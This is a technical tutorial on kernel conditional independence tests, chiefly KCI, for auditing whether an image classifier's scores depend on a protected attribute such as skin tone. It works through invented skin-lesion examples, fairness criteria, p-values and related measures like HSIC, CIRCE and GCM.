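# Kernel conditional independence tests for auditing image classifiers for dependence on a protected attribute

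## What the audit asks and which variables it uses

A conditional independence test is a statistical test of whether two variables are still associated after accounting for a third. In a bias audit, the first two are the model's output and a protected attribute, such as sex, race, age or skin tone, on which the output should not depend without justification. The third variable is whatever the auditor accepts as a good reason for different outputs. Kernel tests use numerical scores of how similar data points are, so they apply to numbers, categories and vectors computed from images. The best known is the kernel-based conditional independence (KCI) test, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2011.

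### A model that scores skin lesions

In an invented example, a health service lets patients photograph a mole or sore with a phone, and a model gives each photograph an urgency score between 0 and 1. Patients with high scores see a dermatologist within days, and the rest wait. An auditor wants to know whether the score depends on skin tone. The auditor can collect the model's outputs but cannot inspect its workings.

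Five variables describe each case. The model f maps the photograph X to a score, Ŷ = f(X). The protected attribute A is the patient's skin tone. The legitimate covariates Z are those the auditor accepts as grounds for different scores, here the patient's age and the lesion's diameter and location on the body. The true label Y records whether the lesion was cancerous.

*LesionTABE* (2026) presents a lesion-detection framework that outperformed general practitioners on photographs taken by patients, and names self-triage as a possible use. Skin tone is awkward to audit in such systems because it has no natural categories. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) treats it as a continuous quantity, using the Individual Typology Angle, which is computed from skin colour. The paper also notes that dermatology datasets contain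 many light tones and few dark ones.

The model never receives A as a separate input, but this is weak evidence of neutrality. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that ignoring a protected attribute is ineffective when other features predict it. Here the input is a photograph of skin, in which the attribute is visible.

### Plain and conditional independence

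Ŷ and A are independent if knowing a patient's skin tone tells nothing about the score. As a statement about probabilities, the joint distribution splits into a product:

P(Ŷ, A) = P(Ŷ) · P(A).

They are conditionally independent given Z if, among cases with the same Z, knowing A tells nothing more about Ŷ. The factorisation then holds at every value of Z (strictly, at all but a set of values with probability zero):

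P(Ŷ, A | Z) = P(Ŷ | Z) · P(A | Z).

An equivalent form is P(Ŷ | A, Z) = P(Ŷ | Z), and the usual shorthand is Ŷ ⊥ A | Z.

Neither kind of independence implies the other. Suppose the model flags each lesion as urgent or not, skin tone has two values, and lesion size is the only covariate. The table gives invented counts of flagged lesions for two versions of the model that behave identically on lighter skin.

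| Lesion size | Lighter skin, both versions | Darker skin, version P | Darker skin, version Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Large | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

Version P flags darker-skinned patients far more often overall, so plain independence fails. Conditional independence holds because the rates are equal within each lesion size. The whole gap arises because a larger share of darker-skinned patients have large lesions. Version Q has equal overall rates, so plain independence holds, but conditional independence fails because it flags large lesions half as often on darker skin as on lighter skin. An auditor who looked only at the overall rates in the bottom row would object to P and pass Q.

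Conditional independence is also stricter than a zero gap on average. In *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence*, Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026) construct a university with two departments, the larger receiving two thirds of the applicants. The larger department admits half of the first group's applicants and none of the second's, while the smaller admits all of the second group's and none of the first's. These gaps of 50 and 100 percentage points run in opposite directions and cancel exactly when weighted by department size. Five sixths of the students admitted under this policy graduate, compared with one half under the best policy that treats the groups alike within each department. Yang and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who maximises a reward under an averaged constraint will almost surely choose a policy of this kind, even without intending to deceive. Trained models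 are also products of optimisation, so their auditors have good reason to test conditional independence itself.

### Fairness criteria as choices of conditioning set

Several well-known fairness criteria are the same independence statement with different variables after the bar.

| Conditioning set | Criterion | Example for the lesion model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Demographic parity | Scores have the same distribution at every skin tone. |
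| True label Y | Equalized odds | Among patients with cancerous lesions, scores have the same distribution at every skin tone, and so too among patients with benign ones. |
| Chosen covariates Z | Conditional parity | Among 60-year-olds with an 8 mm lesion on the back, and in every other such group, scores have the same distribution at every skin tone. |

*Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (2020) states that conditioning on an empty set gives demographic parity and conditioning on {Y} gives equalized odds. The name "conditional parity" comes from Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) uses the name "conditional statistical parity" for nearly the same thing, and gives the example that black and white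 defendants with equally many prior convictions should be detained at equal rates. Equal rates amount to independence when the output is a yes-or-no decision, but equal averages are not enough when it is a score, because two groups can have the same average score while one has far more scores at the extremes.

The audit's verdict depends on which of these criteria it uses. Demographic parity is the simplest, but Hardt and colleagues object to it for two reasons. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is more common in one group. If cancer were more common among the lighter-skinned patients who use the service, a model that was always right would violate it.

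A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, because the criterion allows Ŷ to depend on A through Y. Testing the criterion requires Y, however. In the lesion example, a reliable Y requires a biopsy, and patients whom the model scored as low-risk may never have one.

Conditional parity lets the auditor compare patients who match on variables other than the outcome. Ritov and colleagues give the classic example of graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but a comparison within departments showed a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. Adding department to Z therefore reversed the conclusion. The freedom to choose Z is also a weakness, because Z can contain a proxy for the attribute. Ritov and colleagues give the example of postcode and race in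 segregated cities, where a comparison within postcodes would find few people of different races to compare.

If a score meets any of these criteria, so does any decision that depends only on that score. For example, if the urgency score is independent of skin tone given Z, so is a flag set by applying the same cut-off to everyone, whether at 0.7 or any other value. But groups can have equal flagging rates at 0.7 and still differ greatly elsewhere on the scale, so it is better to audit the raw score when it is available.

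### What a statistical test adds

An auditor works from a sample of cases, in which some gap between groups will appear even if the model treats them identically. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises the common practice of computing a single disparity figure and comparing it with a fixed threshold, such as the "four-fifths rule". In small groups the figure is so noisy that it triggers false alarms, and in large ones a fixed threshold can miss real disparities. Dividing the sample into finer groups adds noise because each group has fewer cases. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), one network's gap in true positive rate grew from 26.0 to 35.3 percentage points when the researchers divided skin tone into six groups instead of three. The coarse groups may well have hidden part of the disparity,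 but the added noise could also have widened the gap, and we cannot separate these explanations from the two figures alone.

A hypothesis test accounts for noise by measuring how unusual the data would be if a null hypothesis were true. Here the null hypothesis is that Ŷ ⊥ A | Z. In the large-lesion example, suppose the auditor knows that the model flags 60% of large lesions on lighter skin. The sample contains 20 large lesions on darker skin, and the model flagged 8 of them. If the true rate on darker skin were also 60%, the model would flag 8 or fewer in 5.7% of such samples. This 5.7% is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were correct.

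Before looking at the data, the auditor fixes a level, the highest acceptable false alarm rate. A false alarm, or Type I error, is a rejection of the null hypothesis when it is true. At the usual level of 5%, the auditor rejects when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Eight flags are not enough to reject at this level, though seven would be, with a p-value of 2.1%. A p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, the probability that it is at or below α is at most α, for any chosen level α. *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation* (Lai and Guan, 2024) uses this sense of validity for a test of equalized odds.

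Power is the probability that the test rejects when a given dependence is present. It varies with the size of the dependence and the sample size. If the model's true rate of flagging large lesions on darker skin were only 30%, a test on 20 cases would detect the dependence 77% of the time. If the true rate were 50%, the same test would detect it 13% of the time. With 200 cases, power at the 50% rate rises above 85%.

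If the test is valid, an auditor who rejects at the 5% level will wrongly accuse at most one in twenty models that satisfy the null hypothesis. A failure to reject comes with no similar limit on wrong conclusions. The 8 flags out of 20 are compatible with equal treatment and also with a serious disparity, and the 5.7% is not the probability that the model is fair. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, include reading a p-value that way in their list of 25 common misinterpretations, along with the belief that a large p-value is evidence for the null hypothesis. According to Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, about half of scientific papers wrongly report a non-significant result as showing no effect.

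An auditor certifies a statement by using a procedure that, if the statement is false, keeps the probability of asserting it below a limit set in advance. A valid test can certify dependence by rejecting independence, but a failure to reject does not certify independence. To certify that any dependence is too small to matter, the auditor has to define how much would matter and run a procedure designed to rule that much out.

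Greenland and colleagues warn that a small p-value is a sign that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, and the null hypothesis is only one of them. This matters a great deal for conditional tests, which also assume that the analyst has accounted for Z correctly.

### Why simple comparison within groups breaks down

When Z is a single covariate with two values, an auditor can easily account for it by sorting the lesions by size and comparing skin tones within each group. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) notes that when Z takes a few discrete values and there is enough data, the problem essentially reduces to ordinary independence testing.

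The covariates in the lesion audit, diameter and age, are continuous, so there may be no two patients with exactly the same values. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* that when the conditioning variable is continuous, each of its values comes with only one observed pair of the other two variables. If only one patient has a lesion of 7.32 mm, the audit has one score and one skin tone at that diameter, and a single pair cannot show an association.

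Sorting the photographs into bands fails in two ways. Narrow bands contain too few cases. Eight age bands, five diameter bands and six body sites make 240 combinations, and six skin-tone groups make it 1,440. An audit of 3,000 photographs would have about two per combination on average, and most combinations with dark skin tones, which are scarce, would have none. Wide bands leave differences between the groups. If lesions between 5 and 10 mm average 6 mm on lighter skin and 9 mm on darker skin, a model that responds only to diameter will give the two groups different scores within that band, and the audit will report a dependence on skin tone that Z fully explains. The auditor also has to choose the band boundaries, and with enough freedom in that choice can reach either verdict.

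The alternative is to borrow information from similar cases. If the model's behaviour changes gradually with diameter, the audit can analyse the patient with the 7.32 mm lesion together with patients whose lesions measure 7.1 or 7.6 mm. Doing this systematically requires a measure of similarity.

### Kernels

A kernel is a function that takes two data points and returns a score for their similarity. The most common is the Gaussian kernel,

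k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where ‖z − z′‖ is the distance between the points and ℓ, the lengthscale, sets how quickly similarity fades. For lesion diameters with ℓ = 2 mm, a 6 mm and a 7 mm lesion have similarity 0.88, a 6 mm and a 10 mm lesion 0.14, and a 6 mm and a 16 mm lesion practically zero. With ℓ = 10 mm the 6 mm and 10 mm lesions would score 0.92. Bands with hard edges have given way to a smooth weighting, although the choice of ℓ is still a choice about which cases count as alike.

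Kernels have another property, and it makes them more than a smoothing device. Every kernel corresponds to a list of features φ(z), computed from each data point, such that k(z, z′) is the inner product of the two lists: multiply them entry by entry and add up. For the Gaussian kernel on a single number, the list is infinite. Its entries, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, are

φₙ(z) = exp(−z² / (2ℓ²)) · (z/ℓ)ⁿ / √(n!),

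so it contains every power of z, damped by a common factor. Nobody has to write the list out, because the kernel gives the inner product directly.

The features matter because ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose the lesion model gave its highest scores to medium skin tones and lower scores to both very light and very dark ones. The correlation between score and tone could be exactly zero, even though the correlation between score and the square of tone was large. A method that checks all the features of A against all the features of Ŷ will pick up this pattern and others the auditor never thought of. He and colleagues show that, with Gaussian kernels on all the variables, the quantity the KCI test estimates is zero exactly when conditional independence holds. This holds for the full population, but a finite sample can still be too small to reveal the dependence.

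Kernel-based audits already exist. Ritov and colleagues used a kernel test of conditional parity to examine whether insurers charge more to cover cars in minority neighbourhoods. Ferrara's CONDOR method audits rankings produced by black-box systems. It uses kernels to remove what the legitimate features explain from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then measures the remaining association.

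### Association, use and unfairness

If the test rejects, the auditor can certify that the urgency score is associated with skin tone given age, diameter and body site. The rejection does not establish that the model uses skin tone, in the sense that changing the tone in a photograph, and nothing else, would change the score. It also does not establish that the model treats people unfairly.

A model's scores can be associated with A even if the model doesn't use A. If darker-skinned patients more often attend a clinic with an old camera, and the model gives blurred photographs lower scores, the score will vary with skin tone among patients with the same Z even if the model is insensitive to tone itself. It is also possible for a model to use A without its scores being associated with A. A lesion may stand out less against dark skin, so a model that scores urgency from contrast alone would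 score dark-skinned patients too low. A better model might correct for the surrounding skin tone, and its scores could then be conditionally independent of A because it uses A.

Hardt and colleagues show that data on outputs, attributes and labels cannot always distinguish a score that uses the protected attribute directly from one that uses a correlated feature. In one of their scenarios, the outcome Y is correlated with the attribute, and the most accurate score adds the attribute itself to a measurement that reflects Y. In another, the most accurate score is a single feature, such as income, that is correlated with the attribute and directly determines the chance of the outcome. Most people have different intuitions about these two mechanisms, but Hardt and colleagues choose the distributions so that label, attribute and score have exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios.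 A test of equalized odds would therefore reject equally often in each, and more data on those three variables would not help tell them apart.

Judging whether a model is unfair requires deciding which reasons justify a difference in scores, as well as knowing how the model produces them. Suppose darker-skinned patients reach the service at a later stage of disease, so that at the same age and lesion diameter they are more often seriously ill. Giving them higher scores would violate conditional parity but would be medically right. An auditor who thinks so should argue that stage of disease belongs in Z. A model can also satisfy conditional parity and still be unfair, if Z includes a variable that should not count as a reason for making a patient wait.

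## How the kernel conditional independence test is computed

The KCI test generalises partial correlation, which measures the association between two variables after removing the linear effect of others. To compute the partial correlation for the lesion model, an analyst fits one linear regression that predicts the score from the covariates and another that predicts skin tone from the same covariates. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, which are the observed values minus the predictions. If larger lesions get higher scores and darker-skinned patients tend to have larger lesions, the regressions remove the linear effect of size from both variables, and any remaining correlation has another source.

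### From partial correlation to Daudin's characterisation

When Ŷ, A and Z are jointly Gaussian, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence. With other data, the partial correlation can be nonzero under conditional independence, or zero under conditional dependence. Suppose the score and the skin tone are both high among the youngest and the oldest patients. A linear regression on age leaves this curve in both sets of residuals, so they correlate even if the model does not use skin tone. Residuals can also be uncorrelated despite a strong curved dependence between them.

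A natural fix is to use flexible regressions and then test whether the residuals are independent, rather than just uncorrelated. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) gives an example where this fails. Let Z, N₁ and N₂ be independent standard normal variables, with Ŷ = Z·N₁ and A = Z·N₂. Ŷ and A are conditionally independent given Z, because once Z is known they vary only through N₁ and N₂. The best prediction of either variable from Z is zero, so the residuals are Ŷ and A themselves. They are uncorrelated, but both tend to be large when Z is far from zero, so their squares are correlated. A good test of independence between the residuals will therefore reject even though the null hypothesis of conditional independence is true. The usual significance test for partial correlation also rejects too often. It assumes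 that the products of the residuals have variance 1, but here the variance is 3, so in large samples a test at the 5% level rejects about 26% of the time.

The test avoids this problem by transforming the variables before regressing them on Z. In this example, Ŷ² and A² both have expected value Z² given Z. Subtracting this expected value leaves the residuals Ŷ² − Z² and A² − Z², which are uncorrelated, as conditional independence requires.

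J. J. Daudin proved in 1980 that repeating this for every possible transformation characterises conditional independence exactly. He and colleagues put the result in a form that is easy to interpret. Ŷ and A are conditionally independent given Z if and only if

E[ w(Z) · (f(Ŷ) − E[f(Ŷ) | Z]) · (g(A) − E[g(A) | Z]) ] = 0

for all functions f, g and w whose squares have finite expectations. The two brackets are residuals of transformed variables, and w assigns a weight to each value of Z.

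Without the weighting function w, the condition would only require the covariance to be zero on average over Z, which can happen when opposite biases cancel, as in the two-department university. Because w can equal 1 in any region of Z and 0 elsewhere, the covariance must average zero in every region, and so must be zero at almost every value of Z. The functions f and g include indicators of events, such as a score above 0.7. If the covariance is zero for all such indicators, the conditional probabilities factorise, as conditional independence requires.

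### The quantity behind the test

Checking every function is impossible, but checking a Gaussian kernel's features is enough, because combinations of them can approximate any function with a finite expected square as closely as desired. This property is called L²-universality.

Write φ(Ŷ) for the features of the score. Their expected value given Z = z is the conditional mean embedding,

μ_Ŷ(z) = E[φ(Ŷ) | Z = z],

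and the residual of a case is r_Ŷ = φ(Ŷ) − μ_Ŷ(Z). The attribute has an embedding μ_A and a residual r_A of the same kind. At each value of Z, the covariances between every feature of the score and every feature of the attribute form a table, possibly infinite:

C(z) = E[r_Ŷ ⊗ r_A | Z = z],

where ⊗ multiplies each entry of one list by each entry of the other. Conditional independence means that C(z) is zero at almost every z. The KCI test measures the overall size of these tables by

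KCI = E[ k_Z(Z, Z′) · ⟨C(Z), C(Z′)⟩ ],

where Z′ is an independent copy of Z and the inner product multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up. The function k_Z is the conditioning kernel. It takes over the role of w, because it determines which values of Z contribute jointly to the total.

*Conditional Independence Testing for Random Objects via Generative Models* (2026) derives this kind of measure differently, by comparing the actual joint distribution of the three variables with one that is the same except that the first two are independent at each value of Z. The measure is the squared distance between the mean features of the two distributions. If the kernel on all three variables is a product of separate kernels, multiplying out the residuals shows that this squared distance equals KCI. In an audit, KCI therefore measures how far the model's behaviour is from that of a hypothetical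 model with the same scores at each Z but no remaining link to skin tone.

### Kernels for attributes, scores and covariates

The linear kernel k(a, a′) = a·a′ is sufficient for a binary attribute. Any function of a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 can be written as a straight line, so the attribute itself is the only feature required. The embedding reduces to the probability that A = 1 given Z, and the residual is A minus that probability. A Gaussian kernel would multiply all the attribute's entries in the calculation by the same constant, which does not change the p-value.

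For an attribute with several unordered categories, the natural choice is the indicator kernel, which equals 1 if two cases share a category and 0 otherwise, and so treats all categories as equally different. A continuous measure of skin tone, such as the Individual Typology Angle, calls for a Gaussian kernel, because a linear kernel would detect only dependence that appears in the average tone.

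Many classifiers return a vector of class scores, such as the probabilities of five diagnoses. A Gaussian kernel can be applied to these vectors, with ‖ŷ − ŷ′‖ as the distance between two vectors. A linear kernel detects only differences in the average score of each class, so it misses differences between groups whose scores differ only in spread. If the auditor receives only the predicted class, the indicator kernel is appropriate again.

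A product kernel can combine covariates of different types. For the lesion audit, it could be the product of a Gaussian kernel on diameter, a Gaussian kernel on age, and an indicator kernel on body site. Suppose two patients, aged 50 and 60, have lesions of 6 mm and 7 mm on their backs. With lengthscales of 2 mm for diameter and 10 years for age, their similarity is 0.88 × 0.61 = 0.54. If one lesion were on the face instead, their similarity would be 0.

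The result also depends on the lengthscales for the scores and the attribute. Zhang, Peters and colleagues introduced the test in 2011. In the 2012 online version of their paper, *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, they rescaled all variables to unit variance and used a lengthscale of 0.8 for up to 200 cases, 0.5 for 201 to 1,200 and 0.3 for more than 1,200. For tests without a conditioning set, they used the median distance between pairs of data points, which is still a common default. A 2026 survey, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, lists the type of kernel and its lengthscale among the choices to which kernel tests remain sensitive.

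### Regressing the features on the covariates

The conditional mean embeddings are unknown, so the auditor has to estimate them. The standard method is kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible function of Z and adds a penalty λ on functions that vary too sharply. The fitted embedding is a weighted sum of the features of the observed cases:

μ̂_Ŷ(z) = Σᵢ βᵢ(z) φ(ŷᵢ), with β(z) = (K_Z + λI)⁻¹ k_Z(z).

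Here K_Z is the matrix of covariate similarities between every pair of cases, k_Z(z) is the column of similarities between each case's covariates and the point z, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the covariates sort the cases into strata, with similarity 1 within a stratum and 0 between strata. As λ approaches zero, the prediction approaches the average of z's stratum, because the cases in that stratum get equal weight and all others get none. With λ = 1 and four cases in the stratum, each weight is 1/5 instead of 1/4, so the prediction is 20% closer to zero than the stratum average.

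The weights β depend on the covariates alone. A single set of weights therefore predicts every feature of the score at once, even when there are infinitely many. The later steps need only inner products between residuals, which the auditor can compute without writing out any features. If the same cases serve for fitting the regression and for testing, the matrix of these inner products is

K_Ŷ^c = R K_Ŷ R, with R = I − K_Z(K_Z + λI)⁻¹ = λ(K_Z + λI)⁻¹.

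K_Ŷ contains the similarities between scores. Multiplying it by R on both sides subtracts the predictions. Doing the same to the attribute's matrix, K_A, gives K_A^c = R K_A R.

If the penalty λ is very small and every case has different covariates, R is close to zero. The regression then reproduces each case almost exactly, noise included, and leaves almost nothing in the residuals to test. If λ is too large, part of the effect of Z stays in both sets of residuals. Zhang and colleagues warn that overfitting can hide real dependence and underfitting can raise the rate of false alarms. They found that a fixed λ of 0.001 worked well with one or two covariates. For larger sets, they chose λ and the lengthscales by fitting a Gaussian process, a probabilistic form of kernel regression.

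Later versions of the test give the auditor more choices. Pogodin and colleagues fit the embeddings on separate training data and choose the kernel for each regression by leave-one-out error, which measures how well the regression predicts each case from the others. He and colleagues note that the test can involve up to five kernels, one for each of the three variables and one for each of the two regressions.

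The regression method can also be chosen. For a categorical attribute, Pogodin and colleagues suggest replacing kernel ridge regression with logistic regression or any other classifier, because the task is to predict category probabilities from Z. *Conditional Independence Testing for Random Objects via Generative Models* trains generative models to draw artificial values of each variable given Z. Averaging the features of many draws gives the estimated embedding.

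### The statistic, with eight images

For each pair of cases i and j, the test multiplies together the similarity of their covariates, the inner product of their score residuals and the inner product of their attribute residuals.

mᵢⱼ = k_Z(zᵢ, zⱼ) · (K_Ŷ^c)ᵢⱼ · (K_A^c)ᵢⱼ

The statistic is the average over all pairs:

T = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ mᵢⱼ = (1/n²) Tr( K_Ŷ^c (K_Z ⊙ K_A^c) ),

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry and Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal. K_Z here contains values of the conditioning kernel, which need not be the kernel used in the regressions.

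This invented example uses linear kernels so that the calculation can be followed by hand. The audit has eight photographs, four of small lesions and four of large ones. A = 1 means darker skin, Z is lesion size, and the predictions from Z are the averages within each size.

| Lesion size | A | Score | Score residual | Attribute residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
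| Small | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Small | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| Small | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.15 |
| Large | 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Large | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Large | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Large | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 |

The products sum to +0.4 for small lesions and −0.4 for large ones. The model favours darker skin when lesions are small and lighter skin when they are large.

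With linear kernels, mᵢⱼ is the product for case i times the product for case j, weighted by the conditioning kernel. If that kernel is constant, all pairs have equal weight, and the statistic is the squared sum of the products, divided by n², which gives (0.4 − 0.4)²/64 = 0. If the kernel is 1 for two cases of the same size and 0 otherwise, the sum for each size is squared separately, so the two sums don't cancel and the statistic is (0.16 + 0.16)/64 = 0.005.

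A more elaborate kernel on the scores would not fix the problem with the constant conditioning kernel. The four darker-skinned patients and the four lighter-skinned patients have the same scores, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, in a different order. The full set of scores is also the same for each lesion size. The residual products therefore sum to zero whatever function f an auditor applies to the scores.

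Zhang and colleagues brought in the conditioning variable differently. They attached Z to one of the two variables, for example by replacing Ŷ with the pair (Ŷ, Z), and then regressed the features of the pair on Z. Their statistic is

T₂₀₁₁ = (1/n) Tr( R K̃_(Ŷ,Z) R · R K̃_A R ),

where the tilde means that the features have had their overall average subtracted. Dividing by n instead of n² only changes the scale. The drawback of this version is that it includes a regression of the features of Z on Z itself, whose correct answer is already known. Pogodin and colleagues point out that, for kernels such as the Gaussian, multiplying by k_Z after the regression has the same target and avoids that unnecessary estimate.

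The conditioning kernel is easily omitted. Ferrara uses KCI as a baseline for auditing rankings. The formula given there removes the effect of the legitimate features from the kernel matrices of the ranking and the attribute, but it doesn't attach those features to either variable or multiply by a kernel on them. This is equivalent to using a constant conditioning kernel, and it would give 0 on the eight images. Auditors who use existing software should therefore check which formula it uses.

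### From the statistic to a p-value

The statistic is positive in almost any sample, so the auditor needs to know how large it would typically be under conditional independence. If the embeddings were known exactly, nT would behave in large samples like a weighted sum of squared normal variables,

nT ≈ Σₖ ωₖ ξₖ²,

where the ξₖ are independent standard normal variables. Each ξₖ² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The weights ωₖ depend on the data, and the auditor can estimate them by the eigenvalues of the matrix of the mᵢⱼ, divided by n. The p-value is the probability that the sum exceeds the observed nT, which a computer can find by drawing many sets of ξₖ.

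In the eight-image example with the within-size kernel, nT is 8 × 0.005 = 0.04. The squared products add up to 0.05 for each lesion size, so there are two weights, both 0.05/8 = 0.00625. The probability that 0.00625(ξ₁² + ξ₂²) is at least 0.04 is 4.1%.

Zhang and colleagues stated this limit for embeddings estimated by ridge regression with a fixed penalty. However, He and colleagues found that the sketched proof relies on a property that holds for the true embeddings but may not always hold for these estimates. Zhang and colleagues agreed that the proof has a gap.

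A faster method replaces the weighted sum with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, that has the same mean and variance. Both come directly from the matrix:

mean = (1/n) Σᵢ mᵢᵢ, variance = (2/n²) Σᵢⱼ mᵢⱼ².

The gamma distribution's shape parameter is the squared mean divided by the variance, and its scale parameter is the variance divided by the mean. For the eight images these are 1 and 0.0125, and the gamma distribution matches that of the weighted sum exactly because the two weights are equal. In general the match is only approximate. Zhang and colleagues observed slightly too many false alarms with the gamma approximation, whereas He and colleagues describe it as conservative. In preliminary experiments by Pogodin and colleagues, it did not produce correct p-values. Its error appears to vary with the data and the settings, so it is hard to recommend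 for an audit whose conclusion may be contested.

Pogodin and colleagues use the wild bootstrap instead. The auditor gives each case a random sign qᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and recomputes the statistic as

T* = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ qᵢ qⱼ mᵢⱼ.

Under conditional independence, the residual products have no systematic sign, so random flips leave the statistic roughly its usual size. If there is dependence, the products in some region of Z share a sign, and the flips destroy that pattern. The flips are repeated perhaps a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of T* values at least as large as T. Using normal random numbers instead of signs would reproduce the weighted chi-squared sum exactly.

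Pogodin and colleagues prove that, under the null hypothesis, nT* and nT converge to the same distribution as the sample grows. They also prove that, under any fixed dependence, T* shrinks to zero but T does not. Both results require sufficiently accurate embeddings, because errors in them can create dependence between residuals.

These methods are all designed for large samples, and the eight-image example shows that they can be misleading in small ones. Of the 256 possible sign patterns, 4 give a statistic as large as the observed one, so the wild bootstrap's p-value is 1.6%. But because there are only two lesion sizes, the p-value can also be calculated exactly. Under conditional independence, every way of distributing the two darker-skinned patients among the four images within each size is equally likely. There are 6 × 6 = 36 such arrangements, and 4 of them give a statistic as large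 as 0.005, so the exact p-value is 11%. At the 5% level, an auditor would reject conditional independence with any of the approximations but not with the exact method.

The conditioning kernel also affects the p-value. Suppose the small lesions are all 6 mm and the large ones are all 10 mm, and the auditor uses a Gaussian conditioning kernel with the same residuals. The p-value from the weighted sum is about 6% with a lengthscale of 2 mm and about 65% with a lengthscale of 10 mm.

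Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 200 and 400 cases and between one and five covariates, repeating each setting 1,000 times. False alarm rates were close to the chosen levels of 1% and 5%. The test missed more real dependences as the number of covariates grew, and far fewer when the sample doubled. On linear, Gaussian data, ordinary partial correlation had similar false alarm rates and missed far fewer dependences. An auditor who uses a kernel test for its generality therefore gives up power. Later users have also often found higher false alarm rates than these simulations showed.

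### Related measures

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the version without conditioning. It measures the covariance between all features of Ŷ and all features of A in the whole sample, and a common estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) Tr( K_Ŷ H K_A H ),

where the matrix H subtracts overall averages. For an audit, HSIC tests demographic parity. It is zero for the eight images, whose scores have the same distribution in both groups. Calibrating it is much easier than calibrating KCI, because an auditor can shuffle the attribute among all the cases.

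The conditional cross-covariance operator extends partial covariance to kernel features:

Σ_ŶA|Z = Σ_ŶA − Σ_ŶZ Σ_ZZ⁻¹ Σ_ZA.

Each Σ on the right is a table of covariances between the features of two variables, and the subtracted term is the part of the covariance that Z explains. As written, the operator averages over Z, so it is zero for the eight images. Zhang and colleagues attached Z to Ŷ or A because, with suitable kernels, the operator characterises conditional independence only after that step.

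Fukumizu and colleagues had already built a measure of conditional dependence on this operator, but its distribution under the null hypothesis was unknown, so analysts had to set a threshold by shuffling cases within clusters of similar Z. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, that procedure gave too many false positives even with one covariate, and with more than three it almost never detected real dependence.

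The Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) gives a separate value for each z instead of a single total. Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, define it as

HSCIC(z) = ‖ μ_ŶA(z) − μ_Ŷ(z) ⊗ μ_A(z) ‖,

where μ_ŶA(z) is the embedding of the joint distribution of Ŷ and A given Z = z. The expression inside the bars is the covariance table C(z). With linear kernels, the covariance in the example is 0.4/4 = 0.1 for small lesions and −0.1 for large ones, so HSCIC is 0.1 for both sizes. Nothing cancels, because the criterion takes the size of the covariance before any averaging. Quinzan and colleagues use it as a penalty during training, to push a predictor towards conditional independence.

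Training is also the purpose of the Conditional Independence Regression Covariance (CIRCE), which needs one regression instead of two. It subtracts the prediction from the attribute's features and leaves those of the score as they are:

C_CIRCE = E[ φ(Ŷ) ⊗ φ(Z) ⊗ (φ(A) − μ_A(Z)) ].

Daudin's result also covers this case, so with suitable kernels CIRCE is zero exactly when conditional independence holds. The regression does not involve Ŷ, so a developer can fit it once and reuse it while the model's outputs change during training. In the example, multiplying the raw scores by the attribute residuals still gives +0.4 and −0.4, because the attribute residuals sum to zero within each size.

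As a test, however, CIRCE is usually much weaker because the variation that Z causes in the scores remains in the calculation as noise. In one simulated task, Pogodin and colleagues found that KCI missed almost no real dependences, while CIRCE's miss rate approached 90% as its regression was given more training data.

Shah and Peters proposed the Generalised Covariance Measure (GCM), which works with the variables themselves instead of kernel features. An analyst regresses Ŷ and A on Z by any method, multiplies the two residuals of each case to get Pᵢ, and computes

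GCM = √n · mean(Pᵢ) / sd(Pᵢ).

This statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large samples if conditional independence holds and the regressions are sufficiently accurate, so the test rejects at the 5% level when the value is beyond ±1.96. The denominator is the standard deviation of the products of the residuals. Ordinary partial correlation instead divides by the product of the two residual standard deviations, which is why it fails in the example with Z·N₁ and Z·N₂. When the output is a vector of class scores or the attribute has several components, Shah and Peters compute the measure for every pair of components and take the largest absolute value.

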